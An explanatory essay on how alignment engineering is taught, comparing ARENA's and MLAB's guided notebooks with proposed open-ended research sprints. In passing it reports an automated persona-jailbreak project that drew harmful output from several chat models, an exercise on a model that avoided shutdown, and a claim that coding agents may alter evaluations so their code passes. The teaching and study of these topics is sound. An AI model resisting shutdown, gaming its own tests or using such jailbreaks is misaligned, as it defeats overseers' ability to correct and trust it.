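# Guided notebook exercises and open-ended problems in teaching alignment engineering

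## What alignment engineering students practise, and how exercises range from guided to open

Alignment engineering is the practical work of training, probing and testing AI models to make them safe. Universities and full-time bootcamps teach it mainly through guided exercises and open-ended problems. In a guided exercise, the instructor sets a small coding task and fixes its steps, inputs and correct answer in advance. In an open-ended problem, students choose at least some of the question, method, data and standard of success. Courses commonly use both, and their designers disagree about how much of each a beginner needs.

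### What the job involves

Anthropic advertises for a research engineer in alignment science who will "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments" and who could claim to be both a scientist and an engineer. Gravityer's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, a job-board copy of an Anthropic posting, lists typical projects. An engineer might train a language model to subvert a safety technique, to test how robust the technique is, or write scripts and prompts that produce evaluation questions in bulk. Another project is building software to measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Engineers also contribute ideas, figures and text to papers.

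An ordinary week is more repetitive than that list suggests. One of the ten researchers interviewed for *What is it like doing AI safety work* turns his ideas into code, runs experiments on a cluster of GPUs (the graphics processors that do the arithmetic for neural networks), and uses the results to decide what to run next. Once a week he and his advisor discuss which directions are worth pursuing. He does this for one to six months, until something works or he changes course, and then needs about another month for the final experiments and the paper. The interviewers caution that their ten were not a random sample, and a researcher with an advisor probably has a different schedule from an engineer at a company. Still, this experimental cycle fits Anthropic's description of the job well enough.

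The skills in that cycle are distinct, and a student can write model code for weeks without practising research judgment. Writing model code means expressing an idea as operations on large arrays of numbers, usually in PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks. Running experiments means launching jobs on remote machines, logging what happens and noticing bugs that spoil a result without crashing the program. Deciding which experiment to run takes research judgment, the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments that could prove the researcher wrong, and interpreting results correctly.

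### The technical ideas, and the notebook

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and chat assistants are language models with further training. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

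A probe is a small classifier used to predict some piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. The most common kind, the linear probe, consists of a single direction w and an offset b. It classifies the sentence as true when w·h + b is greater than zero, where h is the activation vector. Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. The engineer adds a multiple of some vector v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and checks whether the output shifts as intended.

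Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Engineers often use LoRA, a method that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Emergent misalignment is a surprising result of some fine-tuning, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A model evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may consist of multiple-choice questions or a task that the model carries out over many steps with tools.

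The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London bootcamp that publishes its teaching material, now has dedicated exercises on these ideas. The 2026 announcement *New ARENA material* describes exercise sets in which students replicate a paper on probing for truth, work with LoRA fine-tunes that show emergent misalignment, and run steering experiments, some of which go wrong.

Students often do such exercises in a Colab notebook, a document that alternates explanation with cells of code. The student runs a cell and sees the resulting number, graph or error message directly beneath it. Colab is a Google service that runs notebooks on Google's computers through a web browser, so students don't have to install anything. Those computers can include a GPU, which lets someone with an ordinary laptop experiment on a small language model.

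### Five steps from guided to open

Exercises differ in how many decisions they leave to the student. The table shows who makes each decision at five points along the range from guided to open.

| Exercise | Question | Method | Data | Code | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a function stub | Instructor | Instructor | Instructor | Student writes one function | Instructor's automated tests |
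| Complete a partly written program | Instructor | Instructor, with details left to the student | Instructor | Instructor and student | Instructor's expected output |
| Replicate a result with guidance | Published paper | Paper, which the instructor breaks into steps | Paper or instructor | Mostly the student | Match with the published result |
| Replicate and add an extension | Paper, then student | Paper, then student | Paper, then student | Student | Published result, then the student's own argument |
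| Pursue one's own question | Student | Student | Student | Student | Student, often with a mentor |

An exercise on the truth probe, for example, might give the student a function stub, which has a name, inputs and a description but no body. The student writes the body so that the function takes activations from a hundred true sentences and a hundred false ones and returns the difference between the two averages, which serves as the probe's direction. An automated test runs the function on chosen inputs and compares its output with that of the reference solution, the instructor's own working code. The student decides only how to write the body, which is perhaps one line long.

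In a partly written program, the student fills several gaps with code that has to work together. The notebook might load the model and the sentences, then leave the student to extract activations from a given layer, compute the direction and score it on sentences the probe has not seen. A mistake in the extraction may only show up three cells later as poor accuracy, so the student gets some practice in debugging. *New ARENA material* contains an exercise of roughly this kind on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Students start with the base model and an adapter, then build the prompts and the code that intervenes in the model's computation.

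Replication means reproducing a published result, often a single figure, with one's own code. In a guided replication, the instructor picks the paper and divides the work into stages. One of ARENA's 2026 exercise sets follows *Thought Anchors*, a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Students regenerate one chunk of the reasoning at a time and measure how much the rest of the solution changes. The published result sets the standard for success, though the guidance still removes much of the work. ARENA tests each notebook in advance so that students don't have to fix broken imports or outdated libraries. A person who replicates a paper alone has to fix these problems, and learns something from doing so.

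An extension is an open question added to a guided exercise or a replication. A student who has rebuilt the truth probe might ask whether a direction found on sentences about cities also works on sentences about arithmetic, or whether it still works after fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment. There may be no figure to match, so the student has to choose a baseline and decide beforehand what result would count against the idea. ARENA's call for applicants to its ninth run gives another example. The course includes a replication of a paper on how GPT-2, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another. Students could then apply the paper's method to other circuits (groups of components that together do one job inside a model) or try to improve it.

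In the most open exercises, students also choose the question. O'Rourke and McDougall's report on ARENA's second run, in 2023, describes a project on attacks that get a language model to play a character willing to break the rules. The participants automated these attacks, tested them across 43 categories of misuse, and got harmful output from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B. They had two mentors, and supervision of this kind is common in open-ended projects.

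Whether an exercise is guided or open depends on who makes the decisions, not on how difficult it is. For example, one of the hardest-sounding of ARENA's 2026 exercises is difficult but fully guided. It asks students to build attribution graphs, which map which of a model's internal features influence which others, from scratch. Students may also get to choose a topic but not the questions they work on. In an older version of its course repository, ARENA required two exercise sets on transformers and interpretability and let students choose freely among six others, all with questions already written.

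Guided notebooks can also include open-ended questions. In the set on emergent misalignment, students receive a failed steering experiment and have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The instructor has chosen the experiment and supplied the data, but students still practise interpreting results, which is a large part of research judgment.

### From MLAB to ARENA

The bootcamp version of this teaching goes back to MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, organised it with Lightcone Infrastructure. The first call for applicants, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021), offered three weeks of teaching in January 2022 and an optional fourth week for capstones, final projects that students choose themselves. "Buck" is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed the curriculum with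 Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Students were to spend a week on PyTorch, a week rebuilding the language models GPT-2 and BERT from scratch, and a week training such models and analysing the results.

Twenty-eight people took part. The call for the second run, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), lists about eight hours of pair programming a day, plus lectures and readings. In pair programming, two people work on the same code, usually taking turns to type. The organisers warned that not everyone would finish the whole curriculum, and said they would rather students understood the material deeply than completed it.

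MLAB's first participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so students might as well study them directly and apply what they learned later. This explains why so many exercises in alignment bootcamps look like ordinary machine learning coursework. MLAB ran again in August 2022. Redwood Research lists no plans for a third run but gives access to the curriculum on request.

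ARENA took over the approach and much of the content. O'Rourke and McDougall write that the 2023 curriculum drew on MLAB, on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, and on feedback from ARENA's first run, which had also drawn on both courses. Like MLAB, the 2023 course emphasised exercises. It lasted six weeks, including 24 days of taught chapters, and ARENA advertised it as comparable to MLAB but longer, with more supervised, open-ended project work. The four-day chapter on training at scale is no longer a separate chapter, and in 2026 ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, with material on emergent misalignment and on models that resist being shut down.

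The eighth run took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations, and 26 people completed it. ARENA gives the timetable as follows:

- 25–29 May: neural network fundamentals (optional)
- 1–5 June: transformers and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour
- 8–12 June: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, including its use in training language models on human preferences
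- 15–19 June: evaluations of language models, with new material on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users
- 22–26 June: capstone projects

All but two participants took the optional week. The capstone week also included careers talks and advice on the job market, which left less than five full days for open-ended work. A hackathon gave participants another chance to run a small project.

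A taught day starts with a lecture, followed by pair programming for most of the day, about six to seven hours in the 2025 programme. Pairs who get stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. At the end of the day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers about the pairing to match them with people they work well with. At least two guest speakers come each week.

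ARENA has scheduled its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with a structure it calls broadly the same as before. According to the call, students gradually get more choice over the five weeks. They begin with structured exercises, choose among exercise sets in some later weeks, and in the last week select a paper to replicate and perhaps extend. ARENA strongly encourages replication as the capstone but will also support other well-scoped projects. Most students therefore spend most of their time on guided work, and even the final week tends towards the middle of the range between guided and open.

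### What guidance gains and what it may cost

Shlegeris defended this approach in the call for MLAB 2. His curriculum had students implement small things in a careful sequence, rather than read papers or replicate whole ones, because he believed that much faster feedback led to much faster learning. A researcher can spend up to six months finding out whether an idea works, while a student whose function is wrong learns this from the test within seconds and can try again while the problem is still fresh. The same test can also grade three hundred more students' functions with little extra work.

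*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, however, written by a research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, argues that the skills ARENA teaches are not the ones the field is short of. The manager says research requires self-directed coding with the help of language models, setting up one's own infrastructure and making decisions about experimental design, whereas ARENA's exercises are typically small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests, and so leave out the uncertainty. A student given a stub knows that a solution exists, that it is probably short, and that the explanation just above the cell contains most of what it needs. Students can get good at using those clues, and pass every test, while learning mainly how to follow the pattern of the notebook.

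Coding assistants make the worry more pressing, since they can fill in many stubs unaided. ARENA used to advise students to do the exercises without them. *New ARENA material* now leans towards letting more people use language models to get through the material faster, completing by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. This is sensible if the aim is to understand a method, but it makes a passed test weaker evidence that the student has understood anything. It also leaves students to judge which exercises are worth doing by hand, which is hard for a beginner.

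## How guided notebooks are built, and the case for starting with them

To write an exercise set, Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, finds existing code for a published result, replicates the result himself, and then cuts his replication into exercises that each test one idea. He has explained the method using three sets from ARENA's interpretability material, on how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, superposition (the way a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions), and function vectors (directions in a model's activations that make it carry out a particular task).

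### Starting from working code

McDougall advises against starting from scratch. He began the GPT-2 exercises with a demonstration notebook that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote for TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the inside of a language model. The notebook already worked partly as a lesson, because Nanda goes slowly, explains what he is doing and why, and keeps the code generic enough for readers to copy into their own projects. For superposition, McDougall had a Colab notebook that Anthropic had published. He had the least existing material for function vectors. He learned the syntax of nnsight, another library for reading and changing activations, from a demo notebook, but otherwise he worked directly from the paper and could ask some of its authors questions.

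He then replicates the main results, though seldom the whole paper, and borrows code wherever he can. Between the code cells he writes explanations for himself of whatever he didn't understand at first, which he later polishes into the text that students read. He puts nearly all the code into functions, leaving one to four lines per cell outside them, and annotates the functions far more heavily than most programmers would. The annotations help students who later read the answers. Writing them also makes him state what each piece of code is for, which helps him see where one exercise could end and the next begin. In all three cases he did most of the replication in one intense weekend.

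McDougall looks for topics that are still being actively researched, combine ideas with coding skills, and involve experiments that don't need much computing power. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for working out which parts of a model cause its behaviour, partly because it consists mostly of carefully executing an exact algorithm and contains few ideas, so he thought students wouldn't find it satisfying. Choosing exercises that students find satisfying is sensible for a bootcamp, where people have to stay motivated for weeks. But a lot of research requires this kind of careful execution, and students will get little practice at it if all their exercises are chosen this way.

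### Cutting the replication into exercises

When McDougall later turns the notebook into exercises, he works out what students need by remembering what he needed. He chooses which theory to teach by asking what he had to know for each part of the replication. To divide up a piece of code, he lists the ideas he had to grasp before writing it and looks for an exercise that tests just one of them. Anything he got stuck on will probably become a hint.

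His early superposition exercises were closer to Anthropic's Colab, with a few lines removed from the blocks of code. A student can often fill a gap like that by looking at the surrounding lines, without understanding the code. Writing an exercise that isolates an idea takes more work, and path patching is a good example.

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", giving it a probability of 68%, compared with 2% for "John". Researchers wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, were responsible. In path patching, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered one whose names no longer point to Mary, and saves the activations from both. The researcher then runs the original sentence again, but replaces the signal that one head sends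 to one later component with the one from the altered sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that connection matters for the prediction.

The later component may be the model's final output or one of several inputs to another head, so the full replication needs many variants of the method. While coding them, McDougall noticed that some were becoming quite complicated, so he made the simplest variant the first exercise. Its path runs directly from one component to the final value of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The model makes its prediction from this final value. Students keep the other heads at their original values, replace one head's output with its output from the altered sentence, and measure how much the score for "Mary" falls relative to the score for "John". The harder variants apply the same idea to a path that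 ends at another head, which requires an extra run of the model.

In the superposition set, McDougall found an idea that the original code had hidden. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that have to represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input, such as the colour red. Features that share the space interfere with each other, and a feature's dimensionality is the share of a dimension that it gets. Let Wᵢ be the vector for feature i, and Uᵢ the same vector scaled to length 1. Then

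Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Uᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every feature, including i itself. Suppose all the vectors have length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others contributes 1 to its own sum and the rest contribute nothing, so its dimensionality is 1. If two features point in opposite directions along the same line, the sum is 2 and each gets half a dimension. Trained networks tend to settle at a few such fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric arrangement. A Cambridge summary of the paper, also called *Toy Models of Superposition*, gives 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon.

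Anthropic's Colab calculated all this inside a plotting function, so a reader could run the cell and see the graph without ever seeing the formula. McDougall thought the concept worth understanding, so he moved the calculation into its own function and had students write it. He later decided that most people could skip it. When he expanded the material in October 2024, he recommended a streamlined version to most students, and *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* lists the geometry of features among the non-crucial topics he cut from that version.

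The function vectors exercises changed because McDougall got confused. If a language model reads a list of word pairs such as "hot: cold, big: small", some of its activations represent the task of finding an opposite. Researchers can average those activations into a vector h. When they insert h into a run on a new word, with no examples, the model tends to produce that word's opposite. In McDougall's first version, students extracted h in one forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output) and inserted it in another. He then realised that nnsight could do both in one pass, and drew a diagram to clarify the difference for himself. This became an extra exercise, in which students adapt their two-pass code to use a single pass. The notebook includes a tidier version of his diagram.

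### What a finished exercise contains

Each section of an ARENA notebook begins with three to six learning objectives. An exercise then has an explanation of the idea, a rating for difficulty and another for importance, and a function stub. A stub for the dimensionality exercise might look like this (the example is invented):

```python
def dimensionality(
    W: Float[Tensor, "features dims"]
) -> Float[Tensor, "features"]:
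    """
    Returns the dimensionality of each feature.
    Row i of W is the vector for feature i.
    """
    # YOUR CODE HERE
```

The expressions in square brackets belong to type hints, which specify what kind of object the function takes and what kind it returns. Here the input is a grid of numbers with one row per feature, and the output is a list with one number per feature. A student who knows these shapes can rule out most wrong answers before running anything. The docstring, the text between the triple quotation marks, describes what the function should do.

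An automated test for this stub could supply five vectors arranged in a pentagon and check that the function returns 0.4 for each, although an incorrect function can pass even a well-chosen test. Students who get stuck can look at a hint or read the reference solution. McDougall provides the solutions for the superposition material in a second Colab that matches the exercises and shows the expected output of every cell. People who don't want to do the exercises can use it as a source of working code.

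McDougall also wants each section to end with something more interesting than a passed test, ideally a graph or text from a language model. He presents this output as a reward, but students can also use it to check their work. If the dimensionality graph shows points scattered everywhere, with no clusters at 1/2 or 2/5, something is probably wrong even if every test has passed.

Other courses have adopted this way of checking. AI for Humanity's *Exercise Class 5*, from the University of Copenhagen, contains an exercise inspired by ARENA's interpretability course. Students feed a model a sequence of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read) followed by the same sequence again. They then calculate the average log probability that the model gives to the correct next token in each half. The exercise includes the expected graph and values, −6.289 for the first half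 and −0.843 for the second, which means the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 0.2% to 43%. The last task is to interpret the output, but a note just after it explains that the model has recognised the repetition and predicts whatever followed the current token last time. Students who read straight on will have made the measurement themselves but won't have had to interpret it.

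### When to read the solution

Because the answers are always there, students have to decide when to look. In 2025, a graduate of ARENA's in-person programme advised people studying the material alone to decide based on what the exercise teaches. If it teaches something central, such as how to implement attention in a transformer, students should leave the solution closed until they are truly stuck. Then they should work out what information they lack, look up only that in the solution, and solve the rest on their own. Other exercises teach something useful but conceptually dull, such as how to log an experiment with Weights & Biases, a popular tool for tracking training runs. The graduate thinks students can just read and remember the answers to these. One reader went further and suggested leaving logging and plotting code to a language model.

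The graduate found the importance ratings a good guide to what to skip and mostly ignored the difficulty ratings, since an exercise can be hard and still essential. This is good advice, but it takes discipline, because readers can easily follow every line of a solution and mistake that for being able to write it. Someone working alone doesn't have a partner and a teaching assistant to help, as bootcamp participants do, so they will get stuck more often and for longer, and will be more tempted to look at the solution.

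Some topics fit the format badly. The graduate described ARENA's exercises on building agents (language models that use tools over many steps) as "fuzzy", because an agent can be built in so many ways that it was hard to tell which one was expected. The advice for those exercises was to look at the solutions more freely. An instructor can write a clean stub for path patching because everyone agrees what path patching is. When a task has many reasonable designs, the student has to guess the author's instead of choosing one.

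The time pressure of a bootcamp also affects which exercises students do. ARENA's notebooks often contain more than anyone can finish in a day, and the graduate typically had no time for any of the bonus material. McDougall has tended to put his more open-ended questions in these bonus sections. An earlier version of *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* had one section that he called "very open-ended", and its single exercise was to replicate a paper with a lot of guidance. In the later version it is bonus material. Students who work through a notebook in order will therefore run out of time just before the part that most resembles research.

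### What the author has already decided

Nanda writes in his TransformerLens notebook that the first step in reverse engineering a circuit is to identify which capability to study. In the GPT-2 exercises, the original researchers and McDougall have already done this for students, along with most of the later steps.

| Decision | What the student receives | What a researcher has to consider |
|---|---|---|
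| Behaviour to explain | Choosing the right name | Whether the behaviour is simple enough to trace and interesting enough to bother with |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Whether a finding in a small model will hold in a larger one |
| Altered sentence | A matching sentence with other names | What else the alteration changes |
| Measurement | How far the model prefers "Mary" to "John" | Whether another measurement would give a different answer |
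| When to stop | The published bar chart | Whether the explanation is complete |

The altered sentence is the easiest of these to underestimate. If a researcher replaced the names with random words, the model would become less confident about "Mary", but the sentence would also become ungrammatical, so the drop in confidence could come from heads that have nothing to do with names. The researcher has to replace them with other names and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Students who are given a suitable pair of sentences will get a clean result and may never realise that somebody had to choose the pair carefully.

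The MATS research manager who wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* pointed out some more practical omissions in the replies to that post. Participants mostly use the hyperparameters (settings such as how fast a model learns) they are given. They don't have time to tune them or to learn to tell when a bad setting has caused a failure. They also learn little about collecting and cleaning data or choosing which GPUs to rent, and they may not read the paper they are replicating. The ARENA graduate advised against spending much time on the papers because the notebooks usually explain enough. This saves hours but gives participants less practice at judging how well a paper supports its claims.

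McDougall also took wrong turns during the replication, and he learned from them by being confused for a while and then working out why. His students get the resulting hints, which is the main reason a guided exercise is fast. It also means that McDougall did most of the research-like work himself, in the weekend before he wrote the exercises.

### Why ARENA keeps its notebooks

By February 2026, when McDougall announced a large batch of new ARENA material, a student could ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to replicate a paper. He therefore had to explain why the notebooks were still useful, and gave four reasons: reliability, pedagogical value, context and skepticism.

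He used "reliability" to mean that each notebook is tested in advance. This was a bigger advantage when students had to fix broken code by hand. Coding agents now fix many such problems in minutes, so the advantage will probably shrink over time.

McDougall's point about teaching value is harder to dismiss. A coding agent given a paper will produce a finished program, and the student then has to work out which few lines contain the idea. McDougall's notebooks introduce ideas in an order that builds on what students already know, explain each step, and include tests that show what each function should do. They also explain why people use each method and how it relates to other exercises and papers. An agent could write some of this if asked, but a newcomer to interpretability wouldn't know to ask, for example, whether the simplest form of path patching should come first.

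Skepticism is the reason most closely connected to research judgment. McDougall thinks agents are good at quickly writing a decent first draft and an evaluation for it, but that with further iterations they may start changing the evaluation so that the code passes. Students who can't spot this will believe the result. He therefore includes exercises on how experiments go wrong, such as one in which students diagnose a failed steering experiment. Another set covers a model that took steps to avoid being shut down before it had completed a list of tasks. Students learn to vary features of the experiment to test whether the behaviour is really misaligned or has a more ordinary explanation, such as the model "just being really dumb".

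This seems to be the best of his four reasons, because students can get working code from an agent but still have to decide whether to believe what it produces. It supports some exercises better than others, since a student can write a correct dimensionality function without doubting anything.

ARENA used to advise against coding assistants because it considered details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention important for a thorough understanding. McDougall still thinks this is partly true, though he now encourages more people to use language models. On ARENA's new website, students can select parts of the course and ask a language model about them in a sidebar, or download them to give another model the background for a project. These features make the notebook more of a reference book than it used to be.

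*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggested replacing ARENA's notebooks with one-week research sprints. Replying for ARENA, JamesH defended the notebooks. He said the field already has many research programmes and relatively few that teach people the skills to join one, so he expected another research programme to add little. He also expected four weeks of sprints to be more effective than four weeks of notebooks if everyone arrived already knowing ARENA's material, but he doubted that such a programme would find enough applicants, because people generally struggle to get through the material by themselves. Another reader calculated that someone who did one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify, and suggested that a programme already focused on research should try the sprints instead.

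Lester, who has helped run admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, broadly agreed. He would be excited to see the sprints, but as a next step after this kind of course or a complement to it. He also thinks a large part of what ARBOx gives people is confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from the notebooks alone. If he's right, some of the benefit credited to guided exercises comes from doing them in person with other people.

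The argument from scarcity is reasonable, although nobody in the discussion counted the programmes. But it is about which kind of programme ARENA should offer, and doesn't settle how any particular student should learn. A student with a free month will find the discussion's warning about what a one-week sprint would be like more useful.

One reader expected that participants would be too rusty to start work straight away in four different research areas, and would probably decide as a group to review the relevant ARENA sections. In this reader's view, the organisers would have to prepare very specific projects of about 20 to 30 hours, with concrete goals, to stop people feeling lost. They would still need teaching assistants, because switching topics every week causes software problems that take hours to fix. JamesH thought that a less structured programme would probably need more help from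 teaching assistants than ARENA does now to work for people at an early stage.

If they are right, beginners wouldn't get the freedom that makes sprints attractive. An organiser who sets the question, limits the scope and defines the goal has made many of the decisions that a notebook author makes, with less time to test the result. The research manager disagreed about who attends, saying that most ARENA participants could already manage a solid sprint. That depends on the cohort. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme and selects people with strong technical skills, but their knowledge of each topic on arrival varies widely.

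### What the case assumes

The case for starting with notebooks assumes that people must be able to code fluently and understand the mechanism in detail before they can develop research judgment. ARENA's course follows this order. In the call for its seventh run, ARENA told applicants that the final project should draw on the skills from earlier weeks and on the guided replications.

Path patching shows why this is plausible. In the simplest variant, the student holds all the other heads fixed, so the experiment detects only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that works by passing information to later heads will seem to do nothing. A student who has written the function will know this, because they wrote the lines that hold the other heads fixed, but one who has only called it from a library could easily conclude that the head is unimportant and plan later work on that basis.

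Experienced researchers also do exercises of this kind. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, includes exercises in writing the individual weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out a chosen algorithm. The researchers found that this helped their own understanding by ensuring they weren't "blurring over any confusions". A participant in the eighth run of ARENA described a similar benefit from a day spent building GPT-2 from scratch, saying it was like learning "months of work in just a few hours". Both accounts are good evidence that detailed exercises improve people's grasp of a mechanism, but they provide little evidence about whether to start with such exercises, since the Anthropic researchers already had plenty of research judgment and the participant was describing how a single day felt.

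The people who recommend guided exercises don't think students need to understand every mechanism, either. The ARENA graduate recommended doing almost all of the transformer exercises, but thought students could treat optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, as black boxes. The graduate thought the same of backpropagation, the calculation of which way to adjust each weight, despite considering that day conceptually important. McDougall made a similar choice when he cut the geometry of features. They must be assuming that only some mechanisms matter for judgment, but nobody seems to have a rule for telling which. It probably depends on the research, since an engineer who trains models needs to know more about optimisers than one who studies finished models.

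When asked about someone who sounded more than capable of teaching themselves interpretability, even JamesH replied that there would probably be better ways to spend the time than ARENA if that was the skill they mainly wanted to improve. The case for starting with guided notebooks is therefore strongest for people who program well but have never studied a model's internals, and who wouldn't get through the material without a course.

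Even for them, it is easier to show that the knowledge is useful than that it has to come first. A student could learn path patching the week a project calls for it, and would then already know what question the method should answer.

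## The case for open-ended research from the start

ARENA spends up to four weeks on notebooks and one on a project. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would have an optional week of preparation followed by four weeks of projects, and would expect people to know the notebooks before they arrive. A MATS research manager who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA wrote the proposal and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 10 January 2026 as TheManxLoiner.

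### Four sprints in four weeks

| Week | Theme | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (optional) | Research engineering | Setting up infrastructure, estimating GPU needs, coding with language models, and some project management and teamwork |
| 1 | Mechanistic interpretability | One-week research project |
| 2 | Evaluations | One-week research project |
| 3 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | One-week project on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw they want to study |
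| 4 | Participant's choice | A deeper project, or work on open-source software alongside the people who maintain it |

The sprints would give participants the uncertainty and decisions that TheManxLoiner finds missing from ARENA's exercises. Suppose a participant in the second week wants to know whether a model flatters its users. They have to decide what counts as flattery, write questions that might bring it out, and choose another model or prompt for comparison. If the model flatters people in 60% of conversations, no automated test can establish whether they have learned something about the model or just written leading questions. In a notebook on the same subject, the instructor would have resolved these problems beforehand.

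The proposal still relies on guided exercises, but applicants would do them in their own time before the course and take an automated quiz on ARENA's material. TheManxLoiner imagines a university running its own interpretability sprint and admitting people who score 80% on 30 questions about four notebooks.

The plan's weakest point is probably its reliance on independent study, given JamesH's doubts about whether people would get through the material alone. TheManxLoiner replied that nobody needs to do all of it, because most of the value is in a few notebooks, and people can get most of that without finishing them. As a participant, TheManxLoiner worked on only two of the five or so large interpretability notebooks, then helped students with the others as a teaching assistant after skimming the start of each. But by then TheManxLoiner had done several AI safety programmes. A strong programmer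 who has never looked inside a language model would find it harder to skim, and one reader expected the entry requirement to exclude many talented coders who don't have time to study independently.

TheManxLoiner accepted that people could also cheat on the quiz, but thought this would matter less than usual because participants would have to share what they produced and other programmes could judge them on that.

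### Shallow projects, mentors and a withdrawn claim

TheManxLoiner asked two language models, Gemini and Claude, to criticise the plan, and answered their objections in the post. One objection was that week-long projects would be superficial and most would fail. TheManxLoiner replied that the purpose is to build skills, and that research often fails anyway. Another objection was to changing topic every week, but ARENA already does that.

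The first answer is reasonable if projects fail for instructive reasons. A participant who finds that their flattery questions were leading learns something about designing experiments. Losing three days to incompatible software mostly teaches them about that software. The comparison with ARENA's pace is less convincing, since ARENA can change topic every week partly because its staff have already tested the notebooks.

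Sprints also need mentors. The proposal is to recruit current participants in programmes such as MATS to mentor for a week each, which would give them some low-stakes practice. TheManxLoiner had found it challenging to lead a three-month project at another programme, AI Safety Camp. The objection that a week is too short for proper mentoring drew the reply that deep mentoring isn't the aim, and that people who work well together can carry on afterwards. That doesn't answer JamesH's point that beginners would probably need more help than ARENA gives now.

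TheManxLoiner originally argued that the sprints would be much easier to scale than ARENA, which teaches about 75 people a year, compared with more than 200 at MATS. TheManxLoiner attributed this gap to ARENA's reliance on teaching assistants, and argued that sprints wouldn't need them, so groups anywhere could run one, perhaps online. JamesH replied that teaching assistants weren't the main limit on ARENA's growth. TheManxLoiner deferred to him and edited the post to say that scalability was no longer an important feature of the plan. Another edit acknowledged that the commenters had found stronger objections than the language models had.

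The case for sprints can still hold, because they might teach people more even if they are just as expensive to run. But when TheManxLoiner restated the main claim, that four sprints would do much more good than four weeks of notebooks, he or she admitted that the post hadn't really justified it, except by deferring to Neel Nanda's advice. Both sides agreed that the difference would be hard to measure.

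### Learning a skill when a project needs it

An ARENA graduate who has since completed MATS gave the most detailed support from a former participant, in a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The graduate enjoyed the course and thought highly of its materials, but said that the mental training from solving its problems had not led to significantly better research. The graduate also said that most of the valuable content, mainly how transformers work and parts of the interpretability material, would fit into a week.

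One ARENA graduate got more from the confidence to pursue research, the validation of being accepted, and the people at the London office where ARENA takes place than from the notebooks. A programme of sprints could provide the same benefits, along with practice in forming a team and developing a question. The graduate also knew of many excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything like the notebooks.

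This is one person's recollection, and MATS makes it harder to interpret. After months of research with a mentor, someone may no longer notice which of their skills depend on earlier exercises. Some people became researchers without doing the notebooks, so the notebooks aren't essential, but those people may have learned the same things elsewhere, such as in a PhD.

The graduate prefers "just in time learning over just in case learning", meaning that people should learn a skill when a project needs it. This saves time because learners don't, for example, spend a week studying reinforcement learning and then never use it. It also gives them a reason to care about the details. The graduate estimated that someone who badly needed the skills taught in one week of ARENA could learn the core ones in about a week.

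That estimate fits poorly with the proposed timetable, in which each sprint lasts only a week. A participant who arrived in the third week without knowing reinforcement learning would finish learning the basics just as the group moved on. Learning as needed works better in a longer project, or in several projects on the same subject. It also depends on people noticing what they don't know, and a beginner who misreads a path patching result may not realise they need to look anything up. A mentor could point out the mistake, which is another reason sprints need mentors.

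### Nanda's advice

Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises people to learn the bare minimum as quickly as possible and the rest by doing research. He allows at most a month for the basics, in which students write a small transformer and learn a few essential techniques, such as linear probes, well enough to code them for GPT-2 small. He warns academic types in particular against spending months reading papers before they write any code.

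Some of the work Nanda recommends for the first month is as guided as anything at ARENA. He suggests an ARENA notebook for the transformer. In another exercise, students get a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, use the difference in average activations between the two sets to steer a model, and check whether its answers become happier. He specifies the question, the method and the expected result.

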